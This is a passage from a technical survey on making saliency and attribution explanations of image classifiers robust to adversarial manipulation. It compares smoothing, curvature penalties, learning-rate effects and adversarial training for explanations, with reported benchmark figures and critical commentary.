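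Later tests suggest that smoothing gives limited protection. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* averaged gradient maps and Integrated Gradients over uniform noise and attacked them on CIFAR-10. On a normally trained network, the smoothed versions kept more of their top-k features and had a higher Kendall's correlation than the unsmoothed ones. On networks whose training already included a defense, smoothing made little difference and did not always improve the scores.

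*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) reports a more favorable result. Its experiment measured the largest change in the SmoothGrad attribution across ten random neighbors of each test input. The average of these maximums approached zero on all three data sets as the number of noisy copies grew. But because the neighbors were random, this result, like a sampled max-sensitivity, is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

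### Taking a median instead of an average

A single extreme value can distort an average over ten noisy copies. If nine copies give a pixel a score of 0.1 and the tenth gives it 0.9, the average is 0.18, nearly double the typical score. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a defense based on the median. This method, MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), runs any existing explainer on noisy copies of the input, then applies a statistical test to each feature's scores.

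One version of the test checks whether a feature is important. If a pixel's median score were below some threshold, each noisy copy would have at most an even chance of scoring above it. The probability that nine or more of ten copies score above it would then be at most 11/1024, or about 1%, so MeTFA marks a pixel with nine such copies as significantly important. With eight, the probability can be as high as 5.5%, just over the usual 5% limit, and the pixel stays undecided. The user can choose the threshold or let MeTFA find the value that best splits the scores into a high and a low group. The 5% level requires at least five copies, but five leave most features undecided, so the default is ten.

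The other version produces a smoothed map by computing a 95% confidence interval for each feature's median and averaging only the scores inside that interval. With ten copies, the formula keeps the second-smallest through eighth-smallest scores.

Gan and colleagues measured stability by adding noise to 100 test images and taking the standard deviation of the scores. For RISE, an explainer that only queries the model, MeTFA cut the standard deviation from 0.116 to 0.050 on DenseNet-169. For gradient maps on ResNet-50 with 50 copies, MeTFA cut it to about 26% of the unsmoothed value. That was only about 10% below SmoothGrad's figure in the same setting, which implies that SmoothGrad alone would have reached 28% or 29%. Most of this gain therefore comes from sampling and not from the median.

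In the two-feature network, the median does worse than the mean. Slightly more than half of the noisy copies of (0.50, 0.49) give the first feature a score of 1 and the rest give it 0, so the median is 1. After the move to (0.49, 0.50), slightly more than half give it 0, so the median is 0. With enough copies, MeTFA therefore reverses as completely as the raw gradient, while SmoothGrad shifts by only 0.04. In a deep network, a pixel's gradient depends on many ReLUs, so its scores probably spread out enough to avoid this. LIME is closer to the two-feature case, because it gives every pixel either 0 or 1 in Gan and colleagues' tests.

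Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA helps against both attackers who don't know about it and adaptive attackers, who design their attacks to defeat it. They considered attacks that change the explanation but keep the prediction, and attacks that change the prediction but keep the explanation. In one example, a network recognized an abacus, but the manipulated map highlighted regions unrelated to it. MeTFA recovered a plausible map from the same manipulated image.

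MeTFA's statistical guarantee doesn't cover attacks, though. For a given input, the median attribution score over random noise probably lies within the interval, but an attacker who changes the input can move both the median and the interval. The evidence that MeTFA resists attacks is therefore experimental, as it is for SmoothGrad.

MeTFA works with explainers that only query the model, whereas β-smoothing needs access to the network's internals. However, MeTFA requires more queries. LIME uses 1,000 per explanation in these tests, so explaining ten copies takes 10,000. MeTFA also doesn't protect against a scaffolded model. If the model applies its harmless rule to every synthetic query, all ten attributions and their median describe that rule.

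### Warped and recolored images

All the attacks on smoothed gradients described so far add a small amount to each pixel's value. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, argue that smoothing protects mainly against these additive changes. People also hardly notice a slight warp or a shift in a picture's colors, though neither is a small addition of this kind.

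*Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Ajalloeian, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the tests, which used 320 ImageNet photographs and a VGG-16 network. As in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, the attacker could see inside the network and tried to produce a chosen map. The defenses were β-smoothing, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient. Uniform Gradient, a variant of SmoothGrad with uniform noise, comes from *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which also proposed a penalty on curvature during training. The thesis compares additive changes alone with additive changes plus warping, and with all three kinds of change together. It reports how close the map came to the target and how visible the change was, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people.

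β-smoothing did best against additive changes. Against the combined changes it lost most of its advantage: the manipulated maps came almost as close to the target as those of an undefended gradient, and the images looked no more altered than under the additive attack, and sometimes less.

SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient were weaker than β-smoothing even against additive changes alone. Those changes brought their maps about as close to the target as they brought undefended gradient maps, but the changes had to be more visible. Warping and recoloring helped the attacker further, though less than they did against β-smoothing. This result is worse for SmoothGrad than that of Dombrowski and colleagues, who rated it as comparable to β-smoothing.

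The curvature bound is consistent with this, since it grows with the distance between the two inputs in pixel values. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along it from 0 to 1, the largest change possible, although a viewer would barely notice. Such a change can cover a large distance on the surface of inputs with equal output, so the gradient can still change direction even in a smooth network.

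In the thesis, smoothed maps also changed less than plain gradient maps when random values replaced the weights in the network's top layers. This lower sensitivity to the weights makes smoothed maps less useful for working out why a network gets something wrong. However, all three smoothing methods scored better on faithfulness than the plain gradient, though SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient did so only slightly.

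Ajalloeian ran the same three attacks on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images against networks that had become smoother through training. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the combined changes again worked better than additive ones, but even the strongest attack did not bring the maps as close to the target as it did on a normally trained network.

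## Does training a network to be less curved make its explanations stable?

Several defenses lower the curvature of the network itself during training, so the same network produces both the prediction and the explanation. A saliency map computed on a smoothed copy explains the copy, and the network that makes the predictions is unchanged. Lowering curvature during training doesn't require generating attacks on explanations, so it usually takes less compute than defenses that do. But the owner has to retrain the network, which may change its accuracy.

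### What the Hessian measures

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the input features:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

Each entry is the rate at which the gradient for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ moves. If the input moves by a small step $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$. The size of that change depends on the direction of the step, and the worst direction belongs to the eigenvalue $\xi_i$ with the largest absolute value. Wang and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient for any step of length up to $r$:

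$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \;\lesssim\; r \max_i |\xi_i|$$

The bound is approximate because the Hessian itself changes along the way.

For the softplus version of the two-feature network $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the Hessian at a point where the features are equal is

$$H = \frac{\beta}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are $\beta/2$ and 0. Raising both features by the same amount doesn't change the gradient, because that direction has eigenvalue 0. Moving them by equal amounts in opposite directions changes the gradient most. With $\beta = 1$, the step from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50) has length 0.014, so the bound on the gradient's change is 0.007, which is also the actual change.

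A ReLU network's Hessian is zero inside each linear piece and undefined at the boundaries between pieces, so penalizing it gives training no useful gradient. Each defense therefore needs a substitute for the Hessian.

### Penalizing the largest eigenvalue

Smooth surface regularization (SSR), the method of Wang and colleagues, adds the top eigenvalue to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\, s\, \max_i \xi_i\Big]$$

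$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $s$ brings the two terms to a similar scale. The eigenvalues belong to the Hessian of the loss, not of the class score. Even in a ReLU network the loss is curved, because it converts the class scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues approximate its Hessian by

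$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and each column of $W$ is the gradient of one class's score. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\tilde H$ has 3,072 rows and columns. It factors into $BB^\top$, though, and the much smaller matrix $B^\top B$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues. With ten classes that matrix is 10 × 10, so finding its top eigenvalue is easy.

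This substitute omits the creases where a ReLU network's gradient jumps. Training can also reduce the substitute without making the network less curved, either by shrinking the gradients in $W$ or by making the predictions more confident, since $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ shrinks as one probability approaches 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether SSR stabilizes maps.

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the explanations of 500 images. The attacker could see inside the network and change each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. The table shows results for the plain gradient explanation when the attack targeted its top 20 pixels, averaged over the four limits. IG-NORM is an earlier defense that directly trains the network to keep its Integrated Gradients stable.

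| Training | Top-20 intersection | Rank correlation | Cosine distance | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.23 | not reported | not reported |
| SSR | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR made the maps more stable as measured by rank correlation and cosine distance. Both measures ignore gradient length, so shorter gradients alone can't explain the improvement. Most of the top 20 pixels still changed. IG-NORM's maps were far more stable, but it misclassified half of its training images.

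Wang and colleagues describe SSR's effect on accuracy as insignificant, but they don't report the ordinary network's accuracy. ResNet-20s usually exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, so the loss may be considerable. Raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.9 cut training accuracy after 25 epochs from 81% to 62%, with no consistent gain in stability.

For owners who can't retrain their network, the same paper offers Uniform Gradient, which is SmoothGrad with uniform noise. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a pretrained ResNet-50, it cut the average cosine distance under the top-pixel attack from 0.31 to 0.14, slightly better than SmoothGrad's 0.16. On CIFAR-10 it barely helped, cutting the distance from 0.23 to 0.22. It also did less well in Ajalloeian's later ImageNet tests, where the attacker aimed for a chosen map.

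Wang and colleagues also proved a bound for SmoothGrad. If the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance, which is 50 for a probability ($F = 1$) and $\sigma = 0.2$. An attack that shifts every value of a 224 × 224 color photograph by 8/255 covers a distance of about 12, so the bound allows a change of about 600. With these values of $F$ and $\sigma$, the averaged gradient can't be longer than about 4, so the bound gives no guarantee against an attack of that size.

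### Softplus, weight decay and random probes

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) extends the group's 2019 curvature bound, which covered inputs with exactly the same output, to inputs whose outputs differ slightly. Along any path from $x$ to the manipulated input, the gradient changes by at most the length of the path times the largest Hessian norm on that path. The norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is never smaller than the largest absolute eigenvalue, so limiting it limits how fast the gradient can change in every direction.

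They lower this norm in three ways, all during training. The first is to build the network from softplus units with a small $\beta$, and the second is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. For a fully connected softplus network with $L$ layers, let $w_l$ be the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix in layer $l$. They prove

$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{\beta}{4}\,\big(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L\big)\big(w_1 + w_1 w_2 + \dots + w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L\big)$$

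so smaller weights and a smaller $\beta$ both reduce the bound. A generalized version covers ReLU networks and depends only on the weights.

The third way is a direct penalty on $\|H\|_F^2$ at the training images. Computing the Hessian exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which uses the exact penalty as a baseline, applies it only to three tabular data sets for this reason. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it with a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent standard normal draws:

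$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\|Hv\|^2\big]$$

One backward pass gives $v^\top \nabla f$, and differentiating it gives $Hv$. In the two-feature network with $\beta = 1$, the true value is 0.25. The draw $v = (1, 1)$ gives 0 and $v = (1, -1)$ gives 0.5, so single draws are noisy, but the average over a batch is right.

The main test used one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, and the networks reached up to 88% test accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues added noise to all 10,000 test images, at levels that lowered accuracy only mildly, and measured the correlation between the maps from before and after. Networks trained with these methods had clearly more stable maps than an ordinary ReLU network, and combining all three methods helped most. The paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but the noise was Gaussian, so the result is only weak evidence that the maps would withstand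 an attacker.

### Curvature relative to the gradient

Training can reduce a network's Hessian norm without making its explanations more stable. Dividing the network's output by ten divides its gradient and Hessian by ten, so a penalty on the squared Hessian norm falls to a hundredth of its value. The features keep their ranking, the map looks the same once scaled for display, and an attacker can change it just as much as before. The classification loss discourages shrinking the scores, but some of the drop in the penalty may still come from scale alone.

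A cosine term in the training objective, like the one Wang and Kong use, removes this loophole because it ignores length. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019), which introduced the ART defense, uses a training term that pulls an image's gradient map towards the image itself. On CIFAR-10, this term also gave better robustness with cosine distance than with ordinary distance, which the paper attributes to the mismatch in scale between images and gradients.

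Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, fix the scale by division. Their normalized curvature is

$$\mathcal{C}_f(x) = \frac{\|H(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\|H\|_2$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A rescaled network has practically the same normalized curvature.

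Penalizing this quantity directly would be slow, since it means differentiating through the network at least three times. Srinivas and colleagues instead prove that a network's normalized curvature is at most a sum over its layers, in which each layer's own curvature is multiplied by the steepest slopes of the layers up to that point. The sum doesn't depend on the input, so training can lower curvature everywhere and not only at the training images. They then rebuild the layers to keep both factors small:

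- The activation is a centered softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{\beta z}}{2}$, and each layer learns its own $\beta$. Ordinary softplus drifts when stacked: fifty in a row with $\beta = 0.1$ turn an input of 0 into 39. The centered version keeps 0 at 0 and becomes the straight line $z/2$ as $\beta$ approaches zero.
- Each weight matrix is divided by its largest singular value, so no linear layer can stretch its input.
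- Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, gets a learned cap $\gamma$ on its stretching. Removing the stretch completely made networks diverge or fail to train.

The penalty is then $\lambda_\beta \sum_i \beta_i + \lambda_\gamma \sum_j \log \gamma_j$. It uses only one number per activation or batch-normalization layer and no second derivatives. The penalty is no longer a bound, because the sum replaces a product that would grow exponentially with depth.

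Srinivas and colleagues report that their networks have much lower curvature and more stable gradients than standard networks, with similar accuracy, and that training them takes a fraction of the computation of adversarial training. Their analysis leaves out self-attention, so it doesn't carry over to transformers, which now dominate language modeling and much of computer vision.

### Can a larger learning rate do the same job?

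The May 2026 paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* claims that stable maps need no penalty. Stochastic gradient descent trains a network by moving its weights in small steps that reduce the loss, with the step size set by the learning rate $\eta$. A large step overshoots a narrow valley of the loss and bounces out, so training at a high rate can settle only in a wide, flat valley. According to earlier theory for a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to the weights, summed over all directions, is at most $2/\eta$, which is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 at 0.5.

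The paper connects this to explanations through a known inequality. The top eigenvalue of the (approximate) input Hessian is at most the curvature with respect to the weights, divided by a factor $c(x)$ that compares the strength of each layer's signal with its sensitivity to the input. If $c(x)$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises, the limit on input curvature gets tighter. The paper assumes that $c(x)$ doesn't fall and checks this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. But a tighter limit doesn't prove lower curvature, since the curvature at the low rate may already be far below its own limit. The argument also holds only on average and near the end of training, so the paper relies mostly on its experiments.

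The experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A ten-step attack on 500 images per network tried to change the plain gradient map as much as possible. Sensitivity is the distance between the original and attacked maps after both are scaled to length 1, so it ranges from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
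|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6. The high learning rate did not slow training, while the penalty on gradient length made it about four times slower. The paper calls that penalty "explicit curvature regularization", but it differs from both Wang and colleagues' eigenvalue penalty and Dombrowski and colleagues' Hessian estimate, so the experiment doesn't compare the learning rate with either.

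The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the high learning rate. The paper set the low rate, 0.005 for ResNet-50, so that every competing method would train without diverging, and the high rate was a hundred times larger. The high rate also raised accuracy by six points, which suggests the low rate was a poor choice even for accuracy. An owner who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may already have much of the benefit. The standard deviation for the high-rate ResNet-50 was 0.24, more than twice the mean, so the maps for some images must still have changed a lot.

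Results on smaller images were also less consistent. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the high rate reduced the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 but slightly increased that of Integrated Gradients, from 0.11 to 0.14. Using softplus from the start did much better, with sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.04, respectively.

Switching the ResNet-50 to softplus after training, as β-smoothing does for explanations, gave it a sensitivity of 0.00 and an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. β-smoothing still uses the original network for predictions, so a user would not see the drop in accuracy, but the stable map would describe a network that can no longer tell the classes apart.

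### Attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its attention weights set how much each patch draws on the others. Many people use these weights as an attribution map. Softmax, the usual normalization, makes each patch's weights add up to 1. According to the 2026 paper, these maps are less stable when the weights are more concentrated, because sharply focused weights can jump from one patch to another, while nearly uniform weights leave an attacker little room to change the map. A high learning rate makes attention more focused, so it should make these maps less stable.

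To test this, the paper replaced softmax with kernelized attention, which applies a smooth function called GELU to the two quantities that attention compares, then multiplies the results without normalizing. The table gives the sensitivity of five attention-based explainers on Imagenette.

| Explainer | Softmax, low rate | Softmax, high rate | Kernelized, low rate | Kernelized, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
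| Last-layer attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the high rate made four of the five explainers less stable, as predicted. With kernelized attention, it made three more stable, left one unchanged and made one less stable. The paper concludes that removing the normalization restores the benefit of a high learning rate. This holds when the kernelized network is compared with itself at the low rate, but the softmax network at the low rate was still more stable than the kernelized network at the high rate on every explainer except attention flow.

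The CIFAR-10 results don't fully fit the theory either, because the high rate stabilized three of the five explainers even with softmax. Kernelized attention produced gains only with GELU and not with similar activation functions such as softplus, which the paper can't yet explain. It presents the kernelized network as a way to test the role of normalization, not as a finished defense. Changing the attention mechanism also prevents the reuse of pretrained weights, and all the networks in the experiments were trained from scratch.

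## Can a network be trained against attacks on its explanations?

Lowering a network's curvature protects its explanations without using any attack. A more direct defense attacks the explanations during training and adjusts the weights to resist the attacks. It is modeled on adversarial training, the standard way to protect predictions, which Madry and colleagues described in 2017. Each step of adversarial training alters an image to raise the network's loss as much as possible, then updates the weights on the altered image.

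For explanations, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\, \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde x - x\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\Phi(f, \tilde x),\, \Phi(f, x)\big) \Big]$$

where $\Phi(f, x)$ is the attribution, $D$ measures how much two attributions differ, $\varepsilon$ limits the change to the input and $\lambda$ weights the new term. The inner step, the maximum, searches around each training image for the input whose attribution differs most from the original's. The outer step, the minimum, updates the weights $\theta$ to shrink that difference while keeping the classification loss low.

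The two-feature network $\max(x_1, x_2)$ illustrates the outer step's trade-off between accuracy and a stable map. Starting from (0.50, 0.49) with changes of up to 0.01 per feature, the inner step finds (0.49, 0.50), where the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Training could remove the flip by moving the network towards the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, whose gradient is (½, ½) everywhere. At the starting input, the output would only fall from 0.50 to 0.495. At (0.9, 0.1), though, the average is 0.5 and the correct output is 0.9, so moving towards the average would increase the classification loss. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy is lost to make the map stable.

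### Applying Integrated Gradients to the loss

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proposed an early version of this objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\big)\Big]$$

$N(x, \varepsilon)$ is the set of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')$ is Integrated Gradients applied to the loss for a fixed label $y$ instead of the class score, with the original image $x$ as the baseline and the altered image $x'$ as the input. It gives each pixel's contribution to the change in loss between the two images, and $s$ combines these contributions into a single number.

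This is closely related to comparing two attributions. Attributions add up along a path, so if a path runs from a black image to $x$ and then on to $x'$, the attribution for the whole path minus the attribution for its first part is exactly $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$. Ordinary Integrated Gradients goes straight from the black image to $x'$, so for real saliency maps the match is only approximate.

The choice of $s$ determines what the network learns to resist. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $s$ adds up the entries of the list. By completeness, the entries add up to the change in loss, so the objective for one image becomes

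$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'} \big[\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x')$$

Penalizing the plain sum of the changes in attribution is ordinary adversarial training. A plain sum lets contributions cancel. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 4.9, the sum is only 0.1, although the attribution has changed a lot. The sum of absolute values, written $\|\cdot\|_1$, is 9.9.

Chen and colleagues therefore use absolute values in both of their methods. IG-NORM sets $s = \|\cdot\|_1$ and keeps the classification loss on the original image. IG-SUM-NORM combines the signed sum with the sum of absolute values and trains on $\max_{x'} \big[\ell(x') + \lambda \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\|_1\big]$, so it also defends the prediction.

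"Robust Attribution Regularization" shows that two older methods are special cases of its objective. Approximating the integral by its first term turns the added term into a penalty on the norm of the loss gradient, and replacing the sum of absolute values with a plain sum gives adversarial training on predictions. For a one-layer model such as logistic regression, the two sums lead to the same objective, so adversarial training already does everything that IG-NORM would. The gradient of such a model always points in the same direction, and only deeper networks have explanations that need separate protection.

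They tested both methods on four image data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers. They attacked the Integrated Gradients maps with the Ghorbani attack, which had full access to the network. The table gives top-k intersection ($k$ = 1,000 for flowers and 100 for the rest), with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
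|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% (99.2%) | 63% (98.4%) | 71% (98.7%) | 72% (98.3%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39% (90.9%) | 46% (85.7%) | 59% (85.1%) | 72% (85.4%) |
| GTSRB | 54% (98.6%) | 69% (97.6%) | 75% (97.0%) | 74% (95.7%) |
| Flowers | 8% (86.8%) | 56% (83.8%) | 65% (85.3%) | 66% (82.4%) |

Both methods beat adversarial training on every data set, and they lowered accuracy by more than five points only on Fashion-MNIST. The largest accuracy loss on the flower data set, 4.4 points, amounts to six of the 136 test images.

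The optimization went badly. When training on MNIST stopped, the classification loss was around 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that either second derivatives are numerically unstable in deep networks or the architecture is unsuited to the task. Training became more erratic as networks got deeper. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that their IG-NORM network misclassified half of its CIFAR-10 training images.

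### Changing what the inner step looks for

ART, the defense from *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, drops the integral. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of the correct class's score. By the triangle inequality,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\| \;\le\; 2 \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|g(x + \delta) - (x + \delta)\| + \varepsilon$$

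If every gradient map lies close to its own image, and the images lie close together, then the maps lie close together too. ART therefore trains the gradient map to resemble the image. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g^{y}, x) - d(g^{i^*}, x)\big)\Big)$$

where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, $g^y$ is the gradient for the correct class and $g^{i^*}$ is the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class. The loss falls when the correct class's map looks more like the image and the wrong class's map looks less like it. The inner step takes three small steps towards the altered image with the highest $L_{\text{attr}}$, and the outer step then lowers both the classification loss and $L_{\text{attr}}$ on that image. It never compares two attributions. The bound only motivates the method, because it limits plain distance while the loss uses an angle.

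In tests on CIFAR-10, the Ghorbani attack on Integrated Gradients could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The overlap of top pixels was 40% after ordinary training, 69% after adversarial training and 93% after ART, with accuracy of 95.3%, 87.3% and 89.8% respectively. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ART raised the overlap only from 60% to 61%, but Kendall's correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.73.

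ART's score fell to 71% in a second CIFAR-10 test, in which the attacker aimed for a chosen map, and plain adversarial training scored 32%. Aiming for a particular map gives an attacker less freedom than changing the map in any way, so the first attack probably fell well short of the worst case, unless the second was allowed larger changes to the image.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, introduced the general objective at the start of this section and showed that earlier methods are special cases of it. The objective becomes IG-NORM when the attribution is Integrated Gradients with the original image as its baseline and $D$ is the sum of absolute differences. It becomes ART when the attribution is the alignment between gradient and image. The framework also allows a target attribution other than the network's own, such as a region that a doctor has marked.

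Their own versions compare two ordinary Integrated Gradients maps, with a black image as the baseline:

$$D = \frac{1 - r}{2}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the scores of the two maps. The version called AAT keeps the classification loss on the original image, and AdvAAT calculates it on the altered image, which protects the prediction as well. The inner search borrows its second derivatives from softplus, while the maps themselves still come from the real ReLU network.

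The table gives their results in the same format, with $k$ = 50 for the first two data sets, 100 for the next two and 300 for the last. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Data set | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43% (99.4%) | 52% (98.9%) | 52% (98.7%) | 76% (98.4%) | 77% (98.7%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 43% (91.5%) | 71% (87.1%) | 48% (90.2%) | 80% (89.8%) | 81% (86.7%) |
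| CIFAR-10 | 17% (89.9%) | 66% (80.3%) | 93% (89.8%) | 86% (73.7%) | 90% (72.2%) |
| GTSRB | 39% (98.5%) | 72% (94.9%) | 92% (98.5%) | 75% (95.6%) | 84% (91.7%) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 8% (89.1%) | 81% (80.0%) | 92% (82.3%) | 91% (88.4%) | 90% (80.2%) |

ART did poorly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Ivankay and colleagues explain that these images are mostly black, and a black pixel has the value zero, so it adds nothing to the alignment whatever its gradient is. Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 barely helped.

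ART appears not to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but for these two data sets the table reuses figures from the ART paper, which come from a different network. That network scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 before the defense, so ART lowered its accuracy by more than five points. It was also more stable, with an overlap of 40% after ordinary training, compared with 17% here. For GTSRB, the three papers report undefended scores of 39%, 54% and 69%. Some of the differences between the methods therefore come from the networks and test settings, and the ranking of ART above AAT on photographs is uncertain.

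The tests in *FAR* also favor the new methods because they use the same attack and settings as the training, including only seven search steps. A network trained to resist one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

### Doing without the inner search

Searching for the worst input at every training step is slow, and differentiating an attribution requires second derivatives. Tang, Liu and colleagues avoid both in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) by constraining only predictions. Their method, ATEX, fine-tunes an existing network $f$ into a new one, $g$.

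It relies on a simple fact about functions of the form $f(x) = \sigma(\phi^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing curve. The output changes only when the input moves along $\phi$, so the gradient always points along $\phi$, however much its length varies. ATEX pushes the network towards this form around each training image in three steps:

1. It computes a SmoothGrad explanation of $f$ and picks points $x^i$ along that direction.
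2. From each $x^i$ it takes a random step at right angles to the explanation, to a point $x^p$.
3. It trains $g$ to predict at $x^p$ what $f$ predicts at $x^i$.

With $L$ as the loss between two predictions, the objective for each image is

$$L\big(g(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{x^i} \sum_{x^p} L\big(g(x^p), f(x^i)\big)$$

If the explanation assigns all the importance to one feature, the second term trains the network to ignore the others in that neighborhood. The method is limited because the sideways steps are random and will rarely come near the direction an attacker would pick.

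Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with small networks, against a baseline that only used softplus units. One attack reduced the importance of the 50 most important pixels, and another drew importance into a random 5 × 5 patch. On Fashion-MNIST, with changes of up to 0.08 per pixel, the first attack left an overlap of 70% for ATEX and 48% for the baseline. ATEX's accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 88.4% for the ATEX network facing changes of 0.02. On MNIST at 0.08, the overlap was 81% for ATEX and 68% for the baseline, and accuracy stayed near 99%. The baseline did better in one comparison, the patch attack on MNIST at 0.02, where its overlap was 73% and ATEX's was 70%. Tang and colleagues set the size of the training steps equal to the size of the attack, which a real defender would not know. The attack was also milder than the one Chen and colleagues used on MNIST,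 which allowed changes of 0.3.

R2ET, the method in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, protects only the membership of the top $k$ features. If the features are numbered from the highest gradient score $a_1$ to the lowest, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k} \sum_{j > k} \big(a_i(x) - a_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\|$$

The first new term widens the gaps between the top $k$ scores and the others. The second penalizes the Hessian, so that the gaps change slowly as the input changes. For scores of (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and $k = 2$, the narrowest of these gaps is 0.15, between the second and third features. Training with R2ET pushes this gap wider but does nothing to stop the top two features from swapping.

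The theory behind R2ET concerns the average gap along a straight line from the input to an altered one. For an input change of length $\varepsilon$, this average is at least

$$\big(a_i - a_j\big) - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \|H_i - H_j\|$$

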